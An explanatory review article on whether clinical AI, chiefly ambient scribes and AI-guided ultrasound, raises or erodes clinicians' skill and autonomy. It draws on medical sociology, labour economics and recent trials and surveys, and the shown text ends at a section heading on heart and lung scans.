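# Clinician autonomy under AI: working at the top of the licence, or losing skill

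## Clinical autonomy, scope of practice and what the competing accounts predict

Clinician autonomy is the authority of health professionals to decide how to treat their patients, and their say over their own working conditions. A clinician is anyone licensed to treat patients, which includes doctors, nurses, midwives, and the clinical officers who do much of a doctor's work in Kenya and some other countries after a shorter training. Over the past few years, hospitals and clinics have handed parts of this work to artificial intelligence. Some programs draft visit notes from recordings, some mark suspicious spots on medical images, and some warn nurses that a patient is getting worse. Whether this leaves clinicians with more authority and skill or less is disputed. Sociologists argued over much the same question in the 1970s and 1980s, when the pressure on doctors came from hospital chains,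 insurers and the state.

A profession's scope of practice is the set of tasks that law and employers allow it to perform. Clinicians work at the top of the licence when they spend their time on tasks that need their full training and authority. A nurse who spends the morning copying figures from one computer system to another is working well below it. Task shifting means moving a task to a profession with shorter or different training, for example from doctors to nurses. Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice or warnings about a particular patient. Much of the newer software uses large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that are trained on text and can read notes, answer questions and draft documents.

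Deskilling is the loss of a skill that a clinician once had, and it appears as worse performance without AI. Never-skilling is a trainee's failure to acquire a skill because AI did the work that would have taught it. Upskilling is better performance without AI after a period of working with it. All three concern unassisted performance, which is how well a clinician does a task with the AI switched off. Assisted performance, with the AI switched on, can rise while unassisted performance falls.

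Authors do not always distinguish performance with AI from unaided skill. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* (Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues, 2026) cites as evidence of upskilling a study in which radiology residents used an AI tool to score lung disease on chest X-rays. The residents made fewer errors and their agreement with one another rose by 22%. These gains were measured with AI assistance, so they don't show how well the same residents would score an X-ray on their own.

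### Deciding about a patient and controlling the terms of work

The sociologist Eliot Freidson gave the classic account of the two parts of professional autonomy in *Medical Personnel*, an encyclopedia entry from the late 1960s. He separated the content of medical work (what counts as a sound diagnosis, treatment or technical standard) from its terms, which include how the state and employers organise and pay for it. He noticed that the terms varied a great deal between countries. British doctors' associations negotiated them with the state, while Soviet doctors had no independent body to negotiate for them. The content varied much less, and Freidson thought that doctors everywhere were fairly free to settle it among themselves. A clinician's authority to make clinical decisions is now called clinical autonomy, and a say over pace, staffing and tools is called control over the terms of work.

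Freidson traced both clinical autonomy and scope of practice to the state. A medical licence gives its holders a legal monopoly over access to such things as prescription drugs, laboratory tests and hospital beds. Vicente Navarro's *Professional Dominance or Proletarianization* quotes Freidson's conclusion that the profession owes its most treasured possession, its autonomy, to a state from which it is "not ultimately autonomous". A legislature that grants this monopoly can also divide it up differently through scope-of-practice law.

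Freidson is better known for the idea of professional dominance, which he developed in two books of 1970. Light and Levine (1988) point out in *The Changing Character of the Medical Profession* that autonomy alone does not amount to dominance, since many occupations control their own work without having much power. Doctors also controlled the work of others, especially nurses, and had public deference and institutional backing. An AI tool that lets a nurse do part of a doctor's job reduces the doctor's dominance and increases the nurse's autonomy, so whether clinicians gain or lose depends on their profession.

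AI can also affect one kind of autonomy without affecting the other. A program that writes notes leaves clinical decisions to the doctor, but if the manager books two more patients into the time it saves, the doctor has less control over the working day. An alert that a nurse must answer within minutes limits clinical judgement even if the rota stays the same.

### Four accounts of what AI will do

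In the hopeful account, AI takes over work that needs no clinical training. Oettl and colleagues give the fullest version, in which software handles documentation, billing and scheduling, and doctors turn the time and attention they get back to patients, difficult reasoning and procedures. The radiologist Curtis Langlotz made the same forecast for radiologists in 2019, and Miller and Mutha (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Health Workforce*, quote Langlotz's phrase that AI will raise them "to the top of their license". If this is right, clinicians should spend fewer hours on notes and more on hard cases, and their unassisted skill should hold steady or improve because they get more practice at what is difficult. AI scribes do save some doctors time, though how much depends on the product. The weak part of the account is its claim about how doctors will use that time. Miller and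 Mutha summarise a literature review that leaves open whether it will go to the patient in the room or to seeing more patients.

Other writers expect skills to decay. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, distinguish the erosion of skills that doctors already have from "upskilling inhibition", where trainees miss the progressively harder cases through which people become experts. Germenis (2026), in *Ontological deskilling*, sorts the proposed mechanisms into three families: skills may decline from disuse; doctors may show automation bias, accepting a machine's suggestion when it is wrong or missing what it does not flag; or the doctor's role may shrink to approving outputs. All these accounts predict that clinicians who have worked with AI will do worse when it is off or mistaken than if they had never worked with it.

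As of 2025, the evidence that AI erodes clinicians' skills was thin. Natali and colleagues found 22 publications for the systematic part of their review, all of them interview studies, reviews, essays or opinion pieces, with no experiments. Oettl and colleagues argue that deskilling becomes a legitimate worry only once software performs a task entirely by itself, because today's tools make the clinician review, confirm or override each suggestion, which is also practice. This seems too quick, because checking a suggestion exercises less skill than searching without one. In a Polish colonoscopy study, doctors working unaided found fewer precancerous growths after they had begun using a tool that only flags them. Oettl and colleagues do rank never-skilling as a greater long-term threat to medical education than deskilling, so the same people can hold both the hopeful and the worried account.

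A third group of writers cares less about what clinicians can do than about who directs them. The word "deskilling" came from this group. Harry Braverman, in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), used it for what happens to jobs when employers break skilled work into standard pieces that less trained and cheaper workers can do. Medical authors now mostly use the word for a decline in a person's ability. The two can occur separately, since a highly skilled person can hold a deskilled job.

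McKinlay and Stoeckle (1987), in *Corporatization and the social transformation of doctoring*, applied Braverman to American doctors and called the process proletarianization. By this they meant that an occupation loses control over where it works, what it does and how far anyone needs it, and that its work comes to serve the requirements of capitalist production. They listed seven prerogatives at stake:

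- who may enter the profession
- what its training contains
- autonomy over the terms and content of work
- whose patients the patients are
- who owns the tools
- who owns the buildings
- how much the work pays

In their comparison of a doctor in 1900 with a salaried one in 1986, every item moves from the doctor to the organisation. They also borrowed a useful division of lost autonomy from the sociologist Magali Larson. The loss can be economic (the doctor becomes an employee), organisational (managers design systems to raise the doctor's output) or technical (someone else limits the doctor's decisions about diagnosis and treatment). Their best numbers are on the economic kind. In 1985, 47% of American doctors under 36 were on salary, against 19.4% of those over 55.

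McKinlay (1988), in *Introduction*, adds that an occupation's hold on these prerogatives depends partly on how far technology can take over its tasks, which extends the argument to AI. If the argument holds, managers will keep the time that software saves, move tasks to cheaper staff, and use the software's records to compare clinicians. All of this could happen without any clinician losing unassisted skill. Some nurses describe something similar. According to *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust*, National Nurses United, a nurses' union, found in 2024 that 69% of nurses whose employers score patients' needs by algorithm get results that do not match their own assessment. One nurse complained that algorithms had left nurses in "a task job as opposed to a career". A union has reasons to publicise such answers, but the complaint is specific and an employer could check it.

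McKinlay and Stoeckle report that Freidson called proletarianization less a concept than a slogan, and maintained that the law still gave doctors authority over medical work and that their managers were largely other doctors. Light and Levine found no evidence that specialisation, which was supposed to be deskilling doctors, had lowered their incomes. Doctors had specialised for the money, prestige and interest. McKinlay and Stoeckle themselves concede that proletarianization may be so slow that only later historians could confirm it, which makes the thesis hard to test. AI may make testing a little easier, since a hospital introduces a given tool on a given date, and researchers can compare staffing, pace and pay before and after.

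The last account predicts that some skills will be lost and that this won't matter. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, reports an example from Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System. When younger surgeons began to train in laparoscopic and robotic surgery, which work through small cuts, Chehade worried that they would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, "they don't need to open the belly", because surgeons can now deal with many of those complications without doing so. Oettl and colleagues argue similarly that the pocket calculator freed mathematicians for harder problems.

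Obsolescence and harmful deskilling both predict a fall in unassisted performance on a skills test, but they differ on the consequences for patients. Losing a skill is harmless if the tool is nearly always available and seldom fails, and if someone can still tell when it has failed. Chehade's surgeons meet these conditions fairly well, since they replaced one hands-on skill with another and can still see what they are doing. A doctor who can no longer read a scan is in a different position, because reading the scan is also how a doctor catches the software's mistakes. At the same event, Eric Poon, the chief health information officer at Duke Health, said that when the AI is not there "everybody is uncomfortable", which suggests that its availability cannot be taken for granted either. Chehade's example is also one surgeon's recollection about "many" complications, with no count of the patients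 for whom the old skill would still have mattered.

### Which tasks the software removes

Economists have a version of this argument that predicts when the hopeful outcome will occur and when the gloomy one will. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, start from accounting clerks and inventory clerks, who lost routine tasks to computers over the same period. Between 1980 and 2018 the average real hourly wage of bookkeeping and accounting clerks in the United States rose from $13.07 to $18.17, and their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. For stock and inventory clerks the wage fell from $14.30 to $12.43, and the number rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million.

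Autor and Thompson treat a job as a bundle of tasks that every worker in it must be able to perform. In their model, people can do any task at or below their level of expertise and none above it. Computers took over mostly the easy tasks of accounting clerks, such as basic bookkeeping, and left the problem-solving, so the job became more expert, better paid and open to fewer people. For inventory clerks, computers took over mostly the harder tasks and left the counting and stocking. Less expert people could now do the job, so more of them entered and pay fell. Autor and Thompson find the same pattern across 303 occupations. In an MIT Sloan article, Thompson gives the example of taxi drivers, whose knowledge of the streets lost its value when satellite navigation arrived. The number of drivers rose and their wages fell.

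Suppose a doctor spends 2 hours on notes that need expertise level 1, 3 hours on routine visits that need level 2, and 3 hours on complex visits that need level 4. The average level, weighted by hours, is (2 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 3 × 4) / 8 = 2.5.

| The day | Hours worked | Average expertise |
|---|---|---|
| As it was | 8 | 20 ÷ 8 = 2.5 |
| AI takes the notes | 6 | 18 ÷ 6 = 3.0 |
| AI takes the complex visits | 5 | 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6 |
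| AI takes the notes, routine visits fill the 2 free hours | 8 | 22 ÷ 8 = 2.75 |
| AI takes the notes, complex visits fill the 2 free hours | 8 | 26 ÷ 8 = 3.25 |

Taking away the notes raises the average to 3.0, and taking away the complex visits lowers it to 1.6. Without the complex visits, the hardest task left is at level 2, so a clinician with shorter training could do the whole job if scope-of-practice law allows it. If routine visits fill the time freed from notes, the average is 2.75, which is higher than at the start, but the doctor still does 3 hours of complex work and gets no extra practice at anything hard. Only the bottom row matches the hopeful account's prediction, and whether a clinic ends up there depends on who controls the schedule, so the terms of work partly decide what happens to skill.

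Two features of the model limit how well it applies to medicine. Autor and Thompson assume that once a machine takes over a task, nobody needs the expertise for it any more. The model therefore assumes the obsolescence account, which people who fear deskilling reject. It also lets anyone with enough expertise enter a job, whereas medicine requires a licence, and the law may keep a task with doctors long after a nurse with software could do it. Autor and Thompson also acknowledge another possible explanation for the accounting clerks' case, that employers may have needed fewer clerks once each could do more.

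### What a test of deskilling needs

Suppose a hospital gives its doctors a tool that finds lesions on scans and wants to know a year later whether they have lost skill. It needs to compare their unassisted performance before the tool arrived with their unassisted performance afterwards, on cases of similar difficulty. It also needs to test, on the same dates, similar doctors who never had the tool, because results change for other reasons, such as a different mix of patients. Comparing the doctors' results with the tool on and off would measure only how much the tool helps.

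In a hypothetical example, doctors who use an AI tool find 80 of 100 lesions unaided before it arrives and 74 a year later, while doctors who never had it go from 80 to 77. Three of the first group's six lost points would have been lost anyway, so the estimate of deskilling is the other three. If the hospital had tested only the first group, it would have attributed all six to the tool. The Polish colonoscopy study compared before with after and had no group that never used the tool, which is the main reason to treat it as a warning and not yet as a measurement.

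It helps to assign the tool to doctors at random, since otherwise the keenest or the weakest may choose it. It also helps to select at random which cases doctors handle unaided. If doctors save the tool for difficult patients, their unaided cases will be easier, and their unaided performance will look better than it is.

Testing for never-skilling requires a slightly different design because beginners have no earlier skill to measure. Researchers would randomly assign learners to be taught with or without AI, then test both groups without it. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes one such trial outside medicine, run by the AI company Anthropic, in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The trial made the right comparison, but one task and one quiz can show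 little about the effects of months of training.

Automation bias requires a different test. Clinicians work with the AI on, and researchers include cases they know it gets wrong and count how often clinicians accept its wrong answers. A doctor may pass every unassisted test and still do badly on this one.

### How many clinicians use AI, and how many worry

The most quoted figures on fear of skill loss come from a single American survey, Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026). Lenharo, writing in *Nature* in June 2026, reported its finding that 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worry about losing their skills through over-reliance on AI. Wolters Kluwer, which publishes the medical reference UpToDate, commissioned the survey. The polling firm Ipsos ran it from 11 to 14 March 2026, recruiting 203 doctors, 152 nurses and 254 patients across the United States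 from online panels. As Healthcare Dive noted, Wolters Kluwer also sells an AI decision-support product. Fear of deskilling does not obviously help to sell such a product, but distrust of general chatbots, which the survey also asked about, might.

Wolters Kluwer describes the sample as nationally representative. Even if it is, the margin of error is about six points either way for the doctors and seven for the nurses, so the gap between the two professions may be due to sampling error. The survey also asked people how concerned they were about "deskilling", which is not the same as asking whether they fear for their own skills.

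The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, surveyed 1,692 of them in January and February 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), and 1,163 answered the question on skills. Of these, 88% had at least mild concern about some kind of skill loss. But only 28% gave their own skills one of the top two ratings on a five-point scale of concern, compared with 40% for their colleagues' skills and 70% for those of current students and residents. That level of concern about their own skills was more common among doctors with less than ten years in practice (35%) than among those with more than thirty (21%). American doctors' main fear is therefore never-skilling, in which trainees fail to develop skills in the first place. The association does not explain how it recruited respondents, so the exact percentages may be unreliable, but recruitment is unlikely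 to explain the 42-point gap between doctors' concern about trainees' skills and their concern about their own.

Clinicians' use of AI has grown very quickly. Wolters Kluwer found that 74% of doctors and 70% of nurses used generative AI at work at least weekly, up from 38% and 46% a year earlier, and that the share of doctors who never did so fell from 43% to 9%. The American Medical Association reports that over 80% of physicians use AI professionally, but that figure includes 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offers. The share who named at least one use is 72%, up from 48% in 2024. The most common use is summarising research and standards of care (39%), while 17% use AI to assist with diagnosis. Estimates for nurses differ more. McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI* classes most American nurses as low to moderate users and only about 10% as heavy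 users, whereas Wolters Kluwer found that 32% use it several times a day.

The same surveys touch on control over the terms of work. In the American Medical Association's sample, 85% of doctors wanted to be responsible for bringing AI into their practice or to have a say in how that was done. Only 27% of clinicians in the Wolters Kluwer survey knew of a published policy on generative AI where they worked. Of those who did, 22% said the policy set out which responsibilities belong to the clinician and which to the tool.

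None of these surveys measured skill. The doctors in the American Medical Association's sample, who had a median of twenty years in practice, may be right that their own abilities are safe, or they may be missing a slow decline that doesn't show while they are using the software. Peter Bonis, Wolters Kluwer's chief medical officer, told Healthcare Dive that researchers had not yet studied deskilling among clinicians extensively.

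## AI scribes that write the clinic note

An AI scribe is software that records a clinic visit and drafts the clinician's note. American doctors spend an average of 2.3 hours on documentation for every 8 hours of patient care, so scribes are the clearest test of the claim that automation frees clinicians for more skilled work. People who make this claim treat note-writing as clerical, and under Autor and Thompson's model it would be among the less expert parts of a doctor's day. Nearly two-thirds of the health systems that use Epic, a common electronic record, have already deployed a scribe, according to a JAMA editorial quoted in The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*.

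### From the recorded visit to the signed note

*Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology* (Duggan, Gervase and colleagues, 2025) describes how clinicians at the University of Pennsylvania use an AI scribe. The clinician opens the patient's visit in a phone app, asks everyone in the room for consent and starts recording. The conversation then goes on much as usual, except that the clinician has to say physical examination findings aloud, which one participant found awkward. A draft usually appears less than a minute after the clinician stops the recording.

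Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026), in *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*, describe how Abridge, one of the main products, writes a note. Speech recognition turns the audio into a word-for-word transcript. A second system uses the transcript, along with earlier notes and diagnoses in the patient's record, to write a note under the standard headings: history of the illness, physical examination, and assessment and plan (what the doctor thinks is wrong and what to do about it). Another model compares the draft with the transcript and corrects or removes claims that the conversation does not support. In the company's own tests, the speech recognition gets about one word in eight wrong but recognises 97% of medical terms, and the checking model finds 97% of invented claims.

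The clinician then reads the draft next to the transcript. Highlighting a sentence in the note brings up the part of the conversation it came from. The clinician can't alter the transcript but can change anything in the note before signing it into the record.

### Two randomised trials

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Paul Lukac and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles randomly assigned 238 outpatient doctors from 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla, or a control group that worked as usual. The trial ran for two months from November 2024. Nabla cut the time doctors spent writing notes by 9.5% relative to the control group. DAX made no detectable difference. Its estimated effect was a 1.7% cut, with a confidence interval from a 9.4% cut to a 5.9% rise.

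The time saved with Nabla is small. *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, a UCLA Health press release, reports that doctors with Nabla went from 4 minutes 30 seconds a note to 3 minutes 49 seconds, while the control group went from 4 minutes 22 seconds to 4 minutes 4 seconds. The Nabla group therefore improved by 23 seconds a note more than the control group, or less than eight minutes over a day of 20 patients. But doctors used Nabla in only 29.5% of their visits. If the whole saving came from those visits, it would be about 78 seconds for each.

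Doctors with either product reported less strain. Compared with the control group, their scores on a 400-point task load scale fell by about 40 points with DAX and 32 with Nabla, though chance could just about explain the Nabla result. DAX, which saved no measurable time, relieved doctors at least as much as Nabla, which did. A scribe may ease the work without saving time, for example by sparing doctors from having to remember the whole conversation. Or doctors may have given more positive answers because they knew they had a new tool. The trial can't separate these explanations because doctors necessarily knew whether a scribe was drafting their notes.

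*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports the second trial, which took place at UW Health in Wisconsin. It used a stepped-wedge design, in which everyone eventually gets the tool, at a randomly assigned time. The 66 clinicians (48 doctors and 18 nurse practitioners or physician assistants) received the Abridge scribe in week 1, 7 or 13 of a 24-week trial, and those still waiting served as the comparison. With the scribe, clinicians spent about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) less a day on documentation. They used it for a median of 71% of their notes, more than twice the rate at UCLA, which probably explains some of the larger time saving. They had also all volunteered to try it.

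The Wisconsin team's two main outcomes were burnout and professional fulfilment. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, reports that the burnout score fell by 0.44 points, which Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026) describes as a 20% reduction. The fulfilment score rose by 0.14 (p = 0.04). This was not statistically significant, because the investigators had split the usual 5% allowance for false positives between the two outcomes, so each needed a p-value below 0.025.

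In the first analysis, clinicians also did about half an hour less work outside working hours. When the investigators removed the most extreme 3% of observations, the difference shrank to 0.19 hours, and the confidence interval reached zero. The time saved on notes remained after a similar check.

An August 2026 systematic review, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, treats these two trials as the best evidence on scribes. It still rates the evidence that scribes save documentation time as low-certainty, because its pooled estimate favours scribes but is consistent with anything from a large saving to a moderate increase in time. Most of the research covers only two products, Abridge and DAX.

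### How much of the saved time became visits

*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, JAMA, April 2026) is the largest study so far. It was a non-randomised study of 8,581 clinicians at five American academic centres, of whom 1,809 received a scribe. It compared the change in adopters' figures with the change among clinicians without a scribe (a difference-in-differences analysis). Per 8 hours of scheduled patient time, adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation and 13.4 fewer minutes in the electronic record overall. They saw 0.49 more patients a week. Their work in the record outside scheduled hours fell by 3.1 minutes, a difference that could be due to chance.

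At four of the five centres, clinicians chose whether to take a scribe, so adopters may differ from the rest in ways the method doesn't account for. Adopters' raw average documentation time fell from 2.68 to 2.57 hours per 8 scheduled hours after scribes arrived, while everyone else's rose from 2.55 to 2.66. About half of the raw difference between these changes therefore comes from clinicians without a scribe spending more time on documentation.

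An extra 0.49 visits a week is about one more patient a fortnight, a 1.7% increase on the 28.2 patients a week that adopters had been seeing. If an extra visit takes up as much of the schedule as any other, 1.7% of 8 hours is about 8 minutes, compared with 16 minutes saved on documentation. Using the confidence interval for the extra visits, the range is 3 to 14 minutes. The table shows the same calculation for some of the overlapping groups that Rotenstein and colleagues analysed.

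| Clinicians with a scribe | Documentation saved per 8 scheduled hours | Extra visits a week | Visits a week before | Time the extra visits would fill per 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16.0 min | 0.49 | 28.2 | 8 min |
| Attending (fully trained) doctors | 13.3 min | 0.24 | 27.9 | 4 min |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 27.6 min | 1.94 | 30.7 | 30 min |
| Primary care | 26.9 min | 0.18 | 36.3 | 2 min |
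| Medical specialties | 12.5 min | 0.67 | 24.8 | 13 min |

Primary care clinicians saved more time than any other specialty group but used almost none of it for extra visits. The rise in visits for them and for attending doctors could be due to chance. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants saved about as much time as primary care clinicians, and their extra visits would use up all of it. Their work outside scheduled hours also fell by 20 minutes. These two professions seem to have benefited most from scribes at Jefferson Health too. Bruce (2026) reports in *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health* that they got back 2.5 times as much time a day as doctors did. After-hours work there fell by up to 16.6%.

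Some of the saved time that did not become visits probably went into other work in the record, because total time in the record fell by 2.6 minutes less than documentation time did. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest checking earlier notes, answering patients' messages and dealing with test results. About 5 of the 16 minutes remain unexplained because the study did not track how clinicians used their time.

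Some of the time a scribe saves may go to the patient in the room. Tan and Heng (2026), in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, had observers time 169 consultations by nine clinicians in Singapore, some with a scribe and some without. With the scribe, documentation fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per consultation, and the share of time with eye contact rose from 69.6% to 77.1%. Neither the consultation nor the total time per patient got significantly shorter. The study was small and the sessions were not randomised, but it is one of the few that observed clinicians directly instead of relying on software logs.

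The hopeful account also predicts that clinicians will take on harder cases. Aslim and colleagues found evidence for this among 1,868 doctors in one American health network. After doctors became eligible for a scribe, their billed output rose by about 20%. They saw five to six more patients a month and billed about three more visits a month at the two highest levels of complexity.

Aslim and colleagues argue that these visits were truly more complex, since the scribe records more fully what happened in each one. But a fuller note also lets a clinic bill the same visit at a higher level, and Rotenstein and colleagues name this as a possible source of the extra $167 in monthly revenue per adopter in their study. Other estimates are lower. UCSF (the University of California, San Francisco) found that its own doctors' billed output rose 5.8%, and the JAMA result comes to about two extra visits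 a month.

### Who decides how clinicians use the time

The JAMA study found a small rise in visits across five centres, none of which required clinicians to book more patients in return for a scribe. Aslim and colleagues note that American doctors' contracts typically combine a base salary with a bonus that depends largely on billed output, so a doctor who gains half an hour has a reason to fill it with patients even without such a requirement.

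Clinicians do not seem to think they have much room to see more patients, even with a scribe. Duggan and colleagues asked 46 clinicians at Pennsylvania, before and after they used one, whether they could reasonably see more patients in a day. Average agreement on a seven-point scale barely changed, from 3.26 to 3.11, even though the clinicians felt much less drained by documentation. In *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting*, an interview study from November 2026, all the interviewees expected AI to become ubiquitous in health care, and many attributed this to organisational pressure to raise productivity and cut costs.

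Employers also want to keep their doctors. Robert Wachter, who chairs the Department of Medicine at UCSF, told KFF Health News that many health systems are softening their return-on-investment calculations because replacing doctors is expensive. The JAMA editorial, written by researchers at the insurer Kaiser Permanente, also lists retention among the benefits that a count of extra visits would miss. It warns that health systems will squander the saved time if they justify the cost of scribes by booking more patients.

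Afshar and Baumann report that after the Wisconsin trial, the number of clinicians using virtual scribes, people who write the notes remotely, fell from 250 to 35. This cut costs by $4.4 million, and the health system planned to reduce its budget by $2 million. Its clinicians could keep the time they saved partly because the system saved money on other people's jobs. For some people, those jobs were also a route into medicine. Knych, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Scribes Join the Team*, cite a study in which a third of the students at one medical school had worked as scribes before they enrolled.

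It is harder to say whether the JAMA figures support McKinlay and Stoeckle's prediction that managers will keep the time software saves. In the table, visits rose most among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who often have less say over their schedules than attending doctors. But they also saved more time than attending doctors, and nobody recorded who booked the additional patients.

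### Writing the note as part of reasoning

Many medical teachers dispute the assumption made so far, that the note is clerical work. Knych and colleagues argue that students learn to rank information by importance and draw a conclusion from it by writing up a history, an examination, an assessment and a plan. The finished note also shows a teacher where the student's thinking went wrong. *From authoring to editing*, an October 2026 article on trainees' use of scribes, adds that people learn better from what they produce than from what they review (the generation effect), and that they tend to accept a fluent draft quickly. On this view, clinicians who check a good draft are not practising the skill they would have used to write one.

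*The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* extends the worry to practising doctors, who might become passive editors and gradually lose their memory of individual cases. Aslim and colleagues found that doctors in their network left 80 to 90% of the AI's text unchanged, and that the share rose with experience. Aslim and colleagues take this to mean that doctors were learning to conduct visits in a way that suits the software, but growing automation bias would produce the same trend. Distinguishing the two would require a test with planted errors. The UCLA doctors reported that drafts "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies, most often omissions and wrong pronouns. Omissions are particularly easy to miss because the doctor has to notice what isn't in the draft.

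For experienced clinicians the objection probably claims too much, because they had given up much of the writing before scribes arrived. At Pennsylvania, clinicians typed 11.2% of the characters in their notes before the pilot and 7.9% during it. The rest came from sources such as dictation and copied text. In the Wisconsin trial, 56 of the 66 clinicians were already using templates. Clinicians also compose when they dictate, so these figures understate how much thinking went into the old notes, but a scribe replaces a good deal of pasting as well as thinking.

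The worry is also greater for some parts of the note than others. A doctor who writes the assessment and leaves only the history to the software still has to decide what is wrong with the patient. When the software drafts the assessment, it can oversimplify the doctor's judgement. Knych and colleagues give the example of a scribe writing that "the ECG does not show a heart attack" when the doctor's reading of the heart tracing was more nuanced.

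### Students and residents

Trainees still have to learn this skill, and they may also have the most time to gain. In the JAMA study, residents (doctors in specialist training) who used a scribe spent 94 fewer minutes on documentation per 8 scheduled hours and 90 fewer minutes on the record outside scheduled hours. They also saw 2.56 more patients a week. These are by far the largest effects in the study, but they are based on 37 residents with a scribe and 633 without.

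The 37 residents also started out spending more time on documentation than the others, at 6.2 hours per 8 scheduled hours against 5.0. By the end, both groups were at about 4.9. Some of the fall among the 37 would probably have happened anyway, because people who are unusually slow at one point tend to be closer to average later, and residents speed up as they gain experience. Knych and colleagues cite another study in which residents with a scribe felt less burdened by documentation but spent just as long on it.

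This evidence does not cover what the residents learned. The best evidence on learners comes from *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* (2026), a Yale study by Jaideep Talwalkar and colleagues. In May 2025 all 104 first-year medical students examined an actor playing a patient and wrote a note on the case. Afterwards 47 of them volunteered to read an AI-generated note of the same encounter and submit revisions of their own notes. Fourth-year students, who did not know which notes were which, scored them on ten elements such as the history, the physical findings and the assessment.

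Revision changed little except in the chief complaint, the short statement of why the patient came, where the number of fully acceptable notes fell from 21 to 16 and the number of unacceptable ones rose from 3 to 7. Full marks required saying how long the symptom had lasted, and only 8 of the 47 AI notes did so in that section. Some students seem to have followed the AI's shorter version and lost a detail they had previously got right, which would be consistent with automation bias in beginners. But the result is borderline (p = 0.05) and could easily be luck, since there were ten comparisons and no correction for multiple testing.

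Weaker students may have benefited. Of the 12 with the lowest original scores, 9 improved after seeing the AI note, while 8 of the top 12 got worse. Talwalkar and colleagues warn that this pattern, too, may be regression to the mean. Of the 47 students, 26 agreed that the AI notes left out important details, and 10 thought that using them regularly might reduce their ability to learn to write a good note.

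The order of work matters most for interpreting the study, because every student had to commit to a judgement before seeing the AI's version, a method psychologists call cognitive forcing. In an ordinary clinic, the AI draft comes first. The study therefore suggests that an AI note does little harm to reasoning a student has already done, but it did not test what happens when students start from the draft. Talwalkar and colleagues acknowledge this and call for longer trials that compare the two orders.

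None of these studies measured whether anyone's reasoning declined over time, for example by taking away clinicians' scribes after a year and testing whether they could still work through a case as well as before. The Yale students wrote about a single case, the Wisconsin trial lasted 24 weeks, and the JAMA estimates are most reliable for the first five months after a clinician got a scribe.

Teachers have had to write rules without that evidence. A residency programme at Johns Hopkins piloted scribes and proposed seven practices, which AUPO's *Integrating AI Scribes into Medical Education* (2026) summarises for professors of ophthalmology. Residents should show that they can write a sound note before they get a scribe, and a human should edit every draft. Teachers should also use the transcripts to give feedback. Unlike handwritten notes, transcripts let a supervisor see which questions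 a resident asked the patient and which ones the resident forgot. The editing rule will be harder to enforce. If experienced doctors leave more than 80% of a draft unchanged, a supervisor who finds an untouched paragraph can't tell whether the resident checked it or never read it.

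## Ultrasound scans taken by nurses with AI guidance

Unlike scribes, which take over part of clinicians' existing work, AI-guided ultrasound adds a task to nurses' jobs. Heart and lung scans used to require a sonographer (a specialist in taking ultrasound images) or a doctor with extra training. Nurses can now do them after a few hours' teaching, with software guiding how they move the probe. This is task shifting, with AI replacing much of the training once required.

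Sonographers are in short supply. *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound* (Wright, Soh and colleagues, 2026) reports about six sonographers per 100,000 people in Australia, and fewer than four in some regions. In the United States, demand for ultrasound grew by 55% over a decade, while the capacity to train sonographers grew by 23%, according to *Limited echocardiogram acquisition by novice clinicians aided with deep learning* (Kumar, Baum and colleagues, 2025).

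### Why the operator matters and what the software does

An ultrasound probe sends sound into the body and builds a live picture from the echoes. The picture shows only what the probe is pointing at, so its quality depends heavily on the person holding it. For an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, the operator has to find a series of standard views from different points on the chest. The ribs get in the way, the heart shifts with breathing, and its position varies between patients. A slightly wrong angle can make a view useless, and the cardiologist who reads the scan later can't look from another angle.

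*Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography* (Trost, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025) describes a guidance program called HeartFocus. The nurse chooses one of ten views and sees an example image and a starting position for the probe. Once the software recognises parts of the heart, it shows an oval for the probe's current position on top of a fixed arrow that marks the target. The nurse moves the probe until the two match. When the image is good enough, the nurse holds the probe still and the software records a clip. If the image never gets good enough, the nurse can save the best clip so far or record one by hand.

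Other programs work similarly. Ultrasight, the system in Kumar and colleagues' trial, analyses 15 to 30 images a second. For each image, it estimates the view, the image quality, and which way the user should shift or turn the probe. Lung scans need a different method because the operator explores zones instead of looking for exact planes. For these scans, the software labels landmarks on the screen, such as the ribs and diaphragm, and shows a quality meter that rises as the image improves.

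In each case the user holds the probe, but the software determines where to move it next and when the image is good enough, two judgements a sonographer would normally make.

### Heart and lung scans

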